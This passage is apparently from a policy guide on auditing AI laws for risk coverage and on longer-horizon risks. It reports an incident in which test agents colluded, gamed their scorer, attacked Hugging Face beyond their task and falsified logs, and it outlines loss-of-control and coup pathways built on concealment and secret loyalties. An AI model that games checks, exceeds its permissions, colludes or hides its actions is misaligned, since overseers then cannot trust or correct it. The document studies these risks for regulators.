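### What low coverage can and cannot prove

Most of the documents in the MIT and CSET map are American, and most of those are federal. A similar map of EU law would probably show more coverage of loss of control, because of the AI Act. The map is an even poorer guide to Africa, whose national strategies other researchers have studied separately.

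Many of the documents are also bills that Congress never passed, and each counts the same as a major executive order. Others are too narrow to mention most risks. For example, one enacted document in the federal study creates a flood research fellowship at the National Weather Service and lists AI as a possible topic, so nobody would expect it to discuss the concentration of economic power. A breadth of 3% is therefore low only compared with that of other risks, since there is no correct level to measure it against.

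The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the classifier also tends to credit a document with covering a risk when the text contains a lot of language about governance. The high score for "governance failure" is therefore doubtful. The low scores are somewhat more believable, because the classifier found almost no coverage of multi-agent risks despite this bias. But the test used only six documents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative has said that a systematic check of the scores is still under way.

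The most serious gap in the evidence is general law, because AGORA normally leaves out laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. American competition law can restrain a company that dominates the market for AI models, and environmental law can apply to a data centre. Banks and hospitals are already heavily regulated. If AI documents don't cover these subjects, it may be only because officials thought existing law was enough. That explanation is less plausible for AI that pursues its own goals or for AI agents that collude, because older laws were not written with either in mind. An official should worry more about a risk missing from AI documents when general law is also unlikely to cover it.

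The choice of documents can change the ranking too. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, scored a different set of policies, including AI companies' own commitments. Alignment and control ranked first among eight categories, with an average score of 1.04 out of 3, and economic risks ranked last, with 0.30. Only 2% of the scores were 3, which required provisions with enforcement, and the post attributes nearly all of those to two EU laws. The post is not a reviewed study, but its results agree with the MIT map on economic risks and conflict with it on control.

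Official studies show more directly than laws and bills what assessors leave out. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the MIT group's list with the risks described in reports from all 18 American state AI committees that had published one. State governments had asked these committees to study the effects of AI on society, so a narrow mandate can't explain what they left out. The committees gave more weight to benefits than to risks, described the risks briefly and vaguely, and only partly matched the research literature.

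### An audit of one document

An official can apply the same method to a single draft in a few days, and can also borrow some useful practices from a comparison of national policies. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) ties every score to a particular provision, records missing evidence and the date the search ended, and judges a government's policies together instead of picking out one prominent law.

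1. Write down the version of the draft, the date, and the other laws and policies that it relies on.
2. Choose the list of risks before reading. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* has short definitions that will serve. Add any subject that the list splits up, such as loss of control, and anything too new to be on it.
3. Score each risk 1, 2 or 3, and note the passage that justifies every 2 and 3. Ask a second person to score the draft separately. A language model can make the first pass, but a person should check its results.
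4. Record where each risk appears, and check in particular whether the baseline includes it.
5. For each score of 1 or 2, find the reason. Another law may deal with the risk, in which case name the provision. It may lie outside the mandate, or the drafters may have judged it too small or unlikely, in which case ask for their estimate.
6. Send the risks without a good reason back to the drafters, starting with those that could do the most harm.

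For a single document, breadth is the share of the listed risks that it mentions, and depth is the share of the mentioned risks that it covers in detail. A draft that mentions 15 of 24 listed risks and covers five of them in detail has a breadth of 62.5% and a depth of 33.3%. A low percentage on either measure is not necessarily a flaw, since a study of hiring software need not discuss bioweapons.

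The 2021 assessment of the AI Act would score 3 on discrimination and 2 on employment. It would also score 2 on AI that pursues its own goals, because of the workshop robot example. The drafters left that example out of the baseline, so at step 4 the auditor would have had reason to ask them why.

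## Adding the longer-horizon effects

After an audit, the drafters have to write about each risk it found missing. This is hardest for longer-horizon effects, which appear or become large only as AI grows more capable or as people rely on it more. For most of these effects, there is no court judgment to cite. Officials can still set out the steps that would lead to an effect, check which have already happened, and choose something to measure.

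Official assessments tend to give five of these effects a sentence or two, if they mention them at all: loss of control, AI that speeds up AI research, the concentration of economic and political power, falling demand for human labour, and people's gradual loss of influence over institutions that come to run on AI.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, gives drafters a reason to discuss these effects alongside present harms rather than in an annex. It distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A "decisive" catastrophe is abrupt. The usual example is a superintelligent system that pursues a badly chosen goal and seizes whatever resources it needs. An "accumulative" catastrophe starts with smaller disruptions that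 build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until some further shock causes a collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and constant surveillance has worn away trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets crash, rumours drown out official advice, and governments with crises at home can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might also have suffered badly from the attack, but then restored the power.

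The figures in this story are invented, and Kasirzadeh does not offer it as a forecast. She answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can travel quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since the world recovered. She also responds to critics who think the theory is too complex to be useful, arguing that complexity is a reason to monitor how harms interact. But she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so she gives officials no number at which to act.

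The two kinds of catastrophe need different institutions. For the decisive kind, Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI development, with international monitoring and emergency plans. For the accumulative kind, she wants many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that could spread between banks. Assessors who already cover disinformation or job losses could start with little extra work by asking whether each present harm would leave the country less able to cope with the next shock.

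### Loss of control

Most accounts of how people might lose control of an AI system follow roughly these steps:

1. Developers give the system a goal and a way of scoring success, but the score leaves out some of what they want.
2. The system finds a way to raise its score that they did not intend.
3. It gains more access or hides what it is doing, because both help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this "instrumental convergence".
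4. It becomes so capable, or so deeply embedded in other systems, that people can no longer detect or undo what it does.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 went through the first three. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses the agents' messages and logs to reconstruct what they did.

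On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills. Each was supposed to work alone, and OpenAI had mistakenly given some of them tasks with no solution. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days, many of them about how to trick the scoring program. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined it anyway.

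The third step, concealment, is the most worrying part of the record. At least 20% of the agents studied expressed clear interest in tampering with the logs of their own actions. About 7% of the logs evaluated contained some successful falsification, all small in scale. Agents that gave a reason said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found no case in which an agent wrote of fooling a person, but human investigators read the same logs.

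The investigators took no payment and saw more than a thousand unedited transcripts, but they did not examine earlier incidents during training or how OpenAI planned to prevent further incidents. OpenAI chose which non-public details to remove, although the investigators wrote that they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

One of the investigators called the attack a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). A reader offered a simpler explanation, that the system might have been trying very hard to complete its task and hid information because doing so was useful. This may well be right, but it is little comfort, because the four steps never required an AI system to want power for its own sake. It also doesn't explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the rest, although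 the agents that others recruited for this tended to have little budget left.

The missing fourth step is a better reason not to read too much into the attack. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in activity on 12 July to the end of many agents' runs and to a lack of useful results. Nothing in their account suggests that the agents could have withstood a determined effort to shut them down.

To track this risk, an official could record the time between an agent's first unauthorised action and the moment its developer notices. The delay directly measures how well people can see what their systems are doing. A count of incidents is harder to interpret because it rises when companies become more honest. Companies would have to report enough to calculate the delay, and METR has proposed that investigators establish much of what an official would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,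 METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether training had rewarded the behaviour.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Every estimate of how much time officials have to respond depends on how fast AI improves. That pace could change if AI does more of the research. Better models would help find more efficient algorithms, which would produce better models, and so on. People often call this "recursive self-improvement", but some use the phrase for any such feedback and others only for full automation of the research.

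*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. Feedback alone doesn't guarantee this, because ideas usually become harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, firms have needed ever more research to keep improving at the same rate.

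In their model, progress accelerates by itself when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

*return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI*

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computing power to reach the same capability. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1.

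Cunningham and colleagues measure the effect of better algorithms with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate the effect at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency raises the score by about seven points. The remaining quantity is how much each extra point raises research productivity. For each round of improvement to go faster than the last, it has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. At 15%, the seven points nearly triple research productivity, which is about enough to triple efficiency again with no more people or chips.

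Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the effect of each point is growing.

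An official should not take much comfort from the gap between 9% and 15%, because the threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Estimates range widely, and putting four of those that Cunningham and colleagues list into their formula gives quite different results:

| Assumed yearly improvement in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
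| 2.5 times | The first, largest stage of training, for the biggest models | 18% |
| 3 times (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | The first stage of training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | The whole process | 13% |
| 10 times | The whole process | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. These calculations assume that research effort still triples each year. If it now grows faster, the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

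Sceptics have a good argument that a shortage of chips would slow automated research. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments. A million automated researchers would still have to share the same machines. AI might also use up the easy improvements quickly, or run short of good data. *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026), a short note on the same work, replies that the evidence for any one of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. One attempt to measure whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips was inconclusive, and the question remains open.

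Progress could also accelerate in a narrow set of skills. AI improves most easily at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in these tasks alone than across the economy. Growth figures would then be a poor warning, since a finance ministry might see nothing unusual in them while software became much easier to attack.

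The main consequence for an assessment is less time. A regulator that plans to review its rules every five years might face several generations of models between reviews, each a larger step than the last. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

The most useful figure to track is the share of a developer's research budget spent on running AI models to do research. Cunningham and colleagues show how to convert that share into the productivity effect in their formula. With their estimates, the threshold falls between about half and all of the budget. Those estimates rest partly on work from 2023, so the exact level is doubtful, but a rise from 5% to 30% would be informative. They found almost no published data on this share, so it would be sensible for a regulator to ask developers for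 it.

### Concentration of power

Rulers have always depended on other people. A president who orders troops to close parliament needs soldiers willing to do it and civil servants willing to run the country afterwards, and both can refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check once it surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks.

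This could happen in several ways. A leader might replace reluctant staff with AI systems that obey. Someone at a developer might give a system a secret loyalty that would stay hidden until a government depended on it. Or senior people in a company or government might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to gain power gradually. *AI-enabled coups* identifies the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt this, and warns that it could happen in an established democracy.

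Economic power could also concentrate in a more ordinary way. If AI speeds up AI research, a company slightly ahead of its rivals could end up far ahead. It could then spend its profits on influencing the rules that apply to it, and more favorable rules would increase its profits.

Nobody has used AI to seize a country in this way, so the evidence covers only some of what it would require. One of the models in the July incident was an internal OpenAI model, so developers do work with systems that outsiders may not have. The incident also showed that a large AI workforce may need few coordinators. While it was active, a single agent gave out about 10% of all assignments on the shared message board, and hundreds of agents worked on the projects it coordinated, with no human manager.

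Those agents were breaking their owner's rules, however, and a would-be dictator needs AI that follows orders. If developers cannot control their systems, it is reasonable to doubt that a plotter could, but this holds only while control stays poor, and developers are working hard to improve it. Research that makes AI more obedient reduces the risk of losing control but could also make a coup easier. Anyone who assesses the two risks separately will miss this. Davidson and colleagues would limit whom the systems obey through rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and wider access to the best models. Wider access would also give more people dangerous capabilities.

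Competition is a second reason for doubt. Several companies build frontier models, and a plotter at one of them would face rivals with similar tools, as well as courts and an army. That protection weakens if one developer gains a large lead or if a government relies on a single supplier.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. To measure its dependence, a government can use procurement records to find the largest share of those systems that relies on any one model. Counting models is better than counting contracts, because two suppliers may have built their products on the same general-purpose model.

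### Falling demand for human labour

In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century, through the arrival of electricity, the assembly line and the computer. When machines took over some tasks, people moved to others that machines could not do, and wages rose. This is the main reason many economists doubt that AI will make most people's work worthless.

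*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) replies that earlier machines automated narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to decide what to calculate. If AI can do both the old tasks and the new ones, displaced workers have nowhere to move. Firms hire fewer people, wages fall or stop growing, and more of the economy's income goes to the owners of AI systems and the chips they run on. Governments then collect less from taxes on wages.

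Only the first part of this chain has much data behind it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The study followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could affect, and compared workers of different ages.

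The sample showed no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

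Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, with little increase in departures. Base pay did not adjust in the same way. Employment fell mostly in jobs where people mainly use AI to replace their own work, and was flat or rising in jobs where they mainly use AI to help with it.

Critics offered other explanations as soon as the first version appeared in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. They also raise objections that are harder to dismiss. Some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They do not claim that AI caused the gap. SIEPR,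 an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, however, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity in the previous three years. An assessment could fairly state that AI may already be making it harder to start a career in some occupations, and that there is no evidence yet of a general fall in wages or tax revenue.

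The gap between young workers in more and less exposed jobs is also the most convenient measure to track. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) includes a dashboard with monthly figures for the United States. Other governments could produce the same series from the payroll-tax records employers already file.

### A missing budget line

A finance ministry can calculate how a fall in labour's share of income would affect its revenue, even without a forecast. The figures below are illustrative.

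Suppose a state has a national income of €1,000 billion, of which 60% goes to workers and 40% to owners of capital. It raises €400 billion in taxes, half of it from labour, so wages are taxed at one-third on average. Capital income is taxed at 15%, which raises €60 billion, and the remaining €140 billion comes from other taxes, such as those on consumption. Labour's share then falls by 10 percentage points, while national income and tax rates stay the same.

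| € billion, illustrative | Labour's share 60% | Labour's share 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 500 |
| Capital income | 400 | 500 |
| Tax on wages | 200 | 166.7 |
| Tax on capital income | 60 | 75 |
| Other taxes | 140 | 140 |
| Total revenue | 400 | 381.7 |

A drop of 10 points from 60 is a loss of one-sixth, so tax on wages falls by €33.3 billion. The state recovers €15 billion from tax on higher capital income, so its total revenue falls by €18.3 billion, or 4.6%.

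The result depends most on where the extra profit goes. If it goes to a foreign AI company that pays its taxes elsewhere, the state doesn't recover the €15 billion, and revenue falls by 8.3%. This matters particularly to countries that buy most of their AI from abroad. Consumption tax revenue might also fall if people who live on wages spend more of their income than shareholders do, and spending on unemployment benefits would probably rise.

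But if AI also made the economy 5% larger, and other taxes grew with it, revenue would return to about €400 billion. The budget line could therefore be positive, and including only the falling labour share is as selective as including only McKinsey's growth forecast. The baseline should show both, with the tax rates written out so that others can change them.

### Gradual loss of influence

A finance ministry could fill this gap by taxing AI profits more heavily, but Kulveit and colleagues think that could weaken citizens' political position even as it repairs the budget. A government funded by taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content, and it would have much less reason to represent them if its revenue came from a few AI companies instead.

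People influence governments, markets and culture partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, going on strike or refusing to buy something. But Kulveit and colleagues think that people have also had influence because institutions could not work without them. An economy needed workers and customers, and an army needed recruits. As AI takes over this work, institutions can ignore people with fewer consequences. Deliberate acts become less effective too, since a strike achieves little if the employer has an AI system ready to do the job.

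This can happen without any AI system rebelling, through choices that can each be sensible for whoever makes them. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision may lose to one that doesn't. Employment law and payroll taxes apply to people, not software, which makes AI cheaper still. Young people and employers, expecting automation, may spend less on training, leaving fewer people able to take the work back.

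Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments while their share of economic decisions shrinks. Growth figures look excellent, which makes the change easy to miss. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many struggle to meet basic needs. Only absolute disempowerment looks like a catastrophe from the outside, but relative disempowerment could make it much harder to prevent.

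The evidence is thinner than for the other effects, but there are signs of the pressure to delegate. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers, and the model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. A manager who sees such figures will find it hard to justify overruling the model. The fall in hiring of young workers would also fit the account, since people who never get a first job don't become the experienced staff who can check a machine's work. But neither finding shows that an institution has stopped responding to people.

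*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind, including those of Kulveit and Kasirzadeh, for assuming that the technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Building AI takes power stations, planning permission and public order, and people who feel they are losing out can obstruct all of them. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in America in the first three months of 2026. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that resistance gets harder as companies turn economic power into political influence, and that countries which hold back may fall behind those that don't. Both accounts are plausible, and on either one, action is easier while officials, workers and voters still have bargaining power.

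Rules for developers can only partly address the longer-horizon effects of AI, because every model involved might behave exactly as intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a route from displaced workers to people unable to afford basic needs. It places much of the remedy in how society adopts AI and provides for those people. Much of this responsibility falls to ministries of labour, education and social security, which may never see an assessment of an AI law.

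A public body can start by measuring its own dependence on AI. Many agencies require staff to approve an AI system's recommendations, for example on benefit claims, and could track how often staff disagree. A falling rate might mean that the system has improved or that staff have stopped checking its recommendations. To tell the two apart, the agency can insert some recommendations it knows are wrong, stop them before they affect anyone, and record the share that staff catch. If that share drops from 80% to 30% over three years, the AI system is largely making the decisions that staff approve.

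## Deciding while forecasts disagree

All of these effects depend on how capable AI becomes and how soon, which no official can know in advance. Officials therefore face the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which they risk either acting too early or waiting too long. The dilemma arises because AI systems improve within months, but researchers take much longer to work out how those systems affect society.

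A public body can act without settling when transformative AI will come, provided it knows which of its measures depend on the date. This is possible because measures differ in cost and in how easily a government can undo them. A parliament can repeal a reporting duty, for example, but nobody can recall an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) after its developer releases it.

### How the International AI Safety Report works

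Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned the report to get a shared account of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it and has ultimate responsibility for the text. Government-nominated advisers give only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Reviewers also came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products the report assesses.

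Bengio and colleagues describe how strong the evidence for each risk is and where it is missing. They do not say which risks deserve action first, and they warn that including a risk does not mean it is likely or severe. They come closest to giving advice when they say that uncertainty about future progress makes contingency planning across several scenarios "essential".

The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not include the attack on Hugging Face. Officials can get a newer assessment from a UN scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs. The panel has 40 members and must report every year (L'Express' *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA*). In September 2026 it presented a further report on AI agents to the General Assembly. Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system that summer: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue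 it and an environment that allowed it (Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*).

The *International AI Safety Report* had concluded seven months earlier that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they rely on different definitions of loss of control. In the Safety Report, it means that nobody has a clear path to regaining control. The UN panel's definition requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Officials who quote either finding should include its definition.

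### What the forecasters are forecasting

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, an American research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

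Two other sources collect forecasts from larger groups. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Its latest results are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part.

| Forecast made in 2026 | What has to happen | Central estimate |
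|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI researchers alone become more useful to a company than the best human ones without AI | Some time in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | One system passes several tests, including school mathematics and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
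| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May | The same | 2050 |

The last two dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, to which the expert panel gave an 80% chance.

The forecasts differ partly because their definitions do. The later Metaculus date depends on robotics, which hardly matters for a superhuman researcher. But the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also disagree about timing. AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks would also outperform a very good accountant, and Lifland and colleagues think there is at least a one-in-three chance of that before 2028. The panel's median is more than twenty years later, though the panel answered before the summer's incidents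 and some members may have changed their minds.

The forecasts also change quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that the group inferred three months later.

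Most of that last change came from one study. METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that its models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. METR also warned that its index of easily checked tasks might exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow.

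Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That concern is reasonable, but withholding the evidence leaves governments with a very influential forecast based largely on evidence they have not seen.

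### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they do not expect AI to be trivial, but they argue that its effects will take time. A laboratory may invent a method quickly, but companies must then build products with it, customers must adopt them, and organisations must change how they work. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

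Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further where mistakes have serious consequences. They also expect firms and governments to keep people in charge, because systems that nobody controls make poor products. They consider estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy. In their view, governments should reduce uncertainty, build resilience (the ability to absorb damage and recover from it), and be wary of rules that confine AI to a few companies.

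Hospitals fit this account well. Bengio and colleagues note that AI that matches doctors in research settings often takes another three to five years to reach widespread use. Software firms fit it less well, since they adopted coding assistants within one to four years.

Critics reply that slow adoption by customers does not slow AI research. A developer can use its own model as soon as training ends, without waiting for regulators to approve it or hospitals to adopt it. Capabilities could then jump while most of the economy is still adopting an older version. Attackers don't have to wait for adoption either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did so during a test.

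Data can partly answer whether research inside the companies is really changing that fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that the famous forecasts are wrong. He points out that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than in tests, and argues that the gap is growing.

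Naam is right about the level of performance. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, while METR had estimated in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could do half of the test tasks that take around 12 hours. The trend is less reassuring, because the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

METR's own results from late November also partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor said he was not surprised. If research depends mostly on such judgment, faster coding will speed it up only to a limited extent, but nobody yet knows how much research depends on it.

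### Measures that hold up in several scenarios

A plan is bad if it works on only one of these timetables. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that officials should neither assume that they have more than a year nor adopt a plan that fails if superintelligence takes longer. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

One way to follow this advice is to describe several futures and look for measures that would be useful in most of them. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, did this for Europe. CFG's *AI Preparedness* uses five scenarios:

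- Plateau, in which progress slows and open-weight models spread;
- Big AI, in which a few firms dominate;
- Arms Race, in which the United States and China compete and safety suffers;
- Diplomacy, in which a serious incident, or convincing evidence of danger, leads governments to cooperate;
- Takeoff, in which AI fully automates its own research.

The researchers began with more than forty policy options. Each evaluator scored every option for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the scenarios, stated their confidence and picked ten favourites. CFG kept twenty options. It marked an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw a significant downside in some scenario.

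Six options came out as very urgent, including hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, AI-based cyber defence for critical infrastructure, and research into AI safety. The experts could be useful in either scenario, by helping hospitals choose and test products in Plateau or telling ministers what a new model can do in Takeoff.

The scores are still opinions, not evidence, even when an option is scored in five imaginary futures. CFG also describes its twenty options as a system in which missing parts undermine the whole. This weakens the claim to robustness, because a measure that needs nineteen others depends on every government that must pass them. By CFG's own rating, a unified European capital market, another of the six, is very difficult and has little political support. An official with a smaller budget should ask which measures work alone.

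Searching for all-weather measures also tends to exclude a power to halt dangerous training runs, because that power would be very useful in Takeoff but almost useless in Plateau. It may still be worth having, just as people buy fire insurance even though it is useless in years without a fire. To judge such measures, officials need some way to account for how likely each scenario is.

### The break-even probability

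The simplest way is to work out how likely a loss must be for the measure to pay for itself, and only then to ask whether the real probability is higher or lower. The formula is:

*break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of the loss the measure prevents)*

Suppose that a measure costs €1 billion and would halve a loss of €100 billion. If the loss is certain, the measure saves €50 billion. If the chance of the loss is 2%, the expected saving is 2% of €50 billion, or €1 billion, which equals the cost. The measure therefore pays if the loss is more than 2% likely. Small changes in the assumptions can move this threshold a long way:

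| Loss (illustrative) | Share prevented | Break-even probability for a €1 billion measure |
|---|---|---|
| €100 billion | Half | 2% |
| €100 billion, 24 years away, discounted at 3% a year | Half | 4.1% |
| €100 billion | One-tenth | 10% |
| €10 billion | Half | 20% |
| €10 trillion | Half | 0.02% |

People who disagree about the probability of a loss can often agree about the decision. If a measure is justified whenever that probability exceeds 2%, someone who estimates it at 5% and someone who estimates it at 40% should both support the measure. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, because officials need to know only whether the probability is above the threshold.

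Sometimes forecasts fall on both sides of the break-even threshold. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study on whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%. If, purely for illustration, one in five such accelerations led to the €100 billion loss, the chance of a loss by this route would be 4% on the experts' forecast and 1.6% on the superforecasters'. The measure would be worth its cost only on the experts' forecast, so the officials know which disagreement matters but still have to decide.

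The last row of the table shows how easily someone can abuse the method. A campaigner who wants the measure can claim a loss of €10 trillion, which lowers the threshold to one in 5,000. A claimed loss of €1,000 trillion lowers it to one in 500,000. Nobody can show that the probability of an unprecedented event is lower than that, so the measure passes whatever the evidence. One lobbyist can also use the same invented loss to argue for stopping AI development, while another uses it to argue for speeding development up so that a hostile country does not develop transformative AI first.

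Opponents can use the same trick with costs. If they count €59 billion of forecast growth as a cost of the measure, its total cost rises to €60 billion. The measure can save at most €50 billion, so it then fails a cost-benefit test even if the loss is certain.

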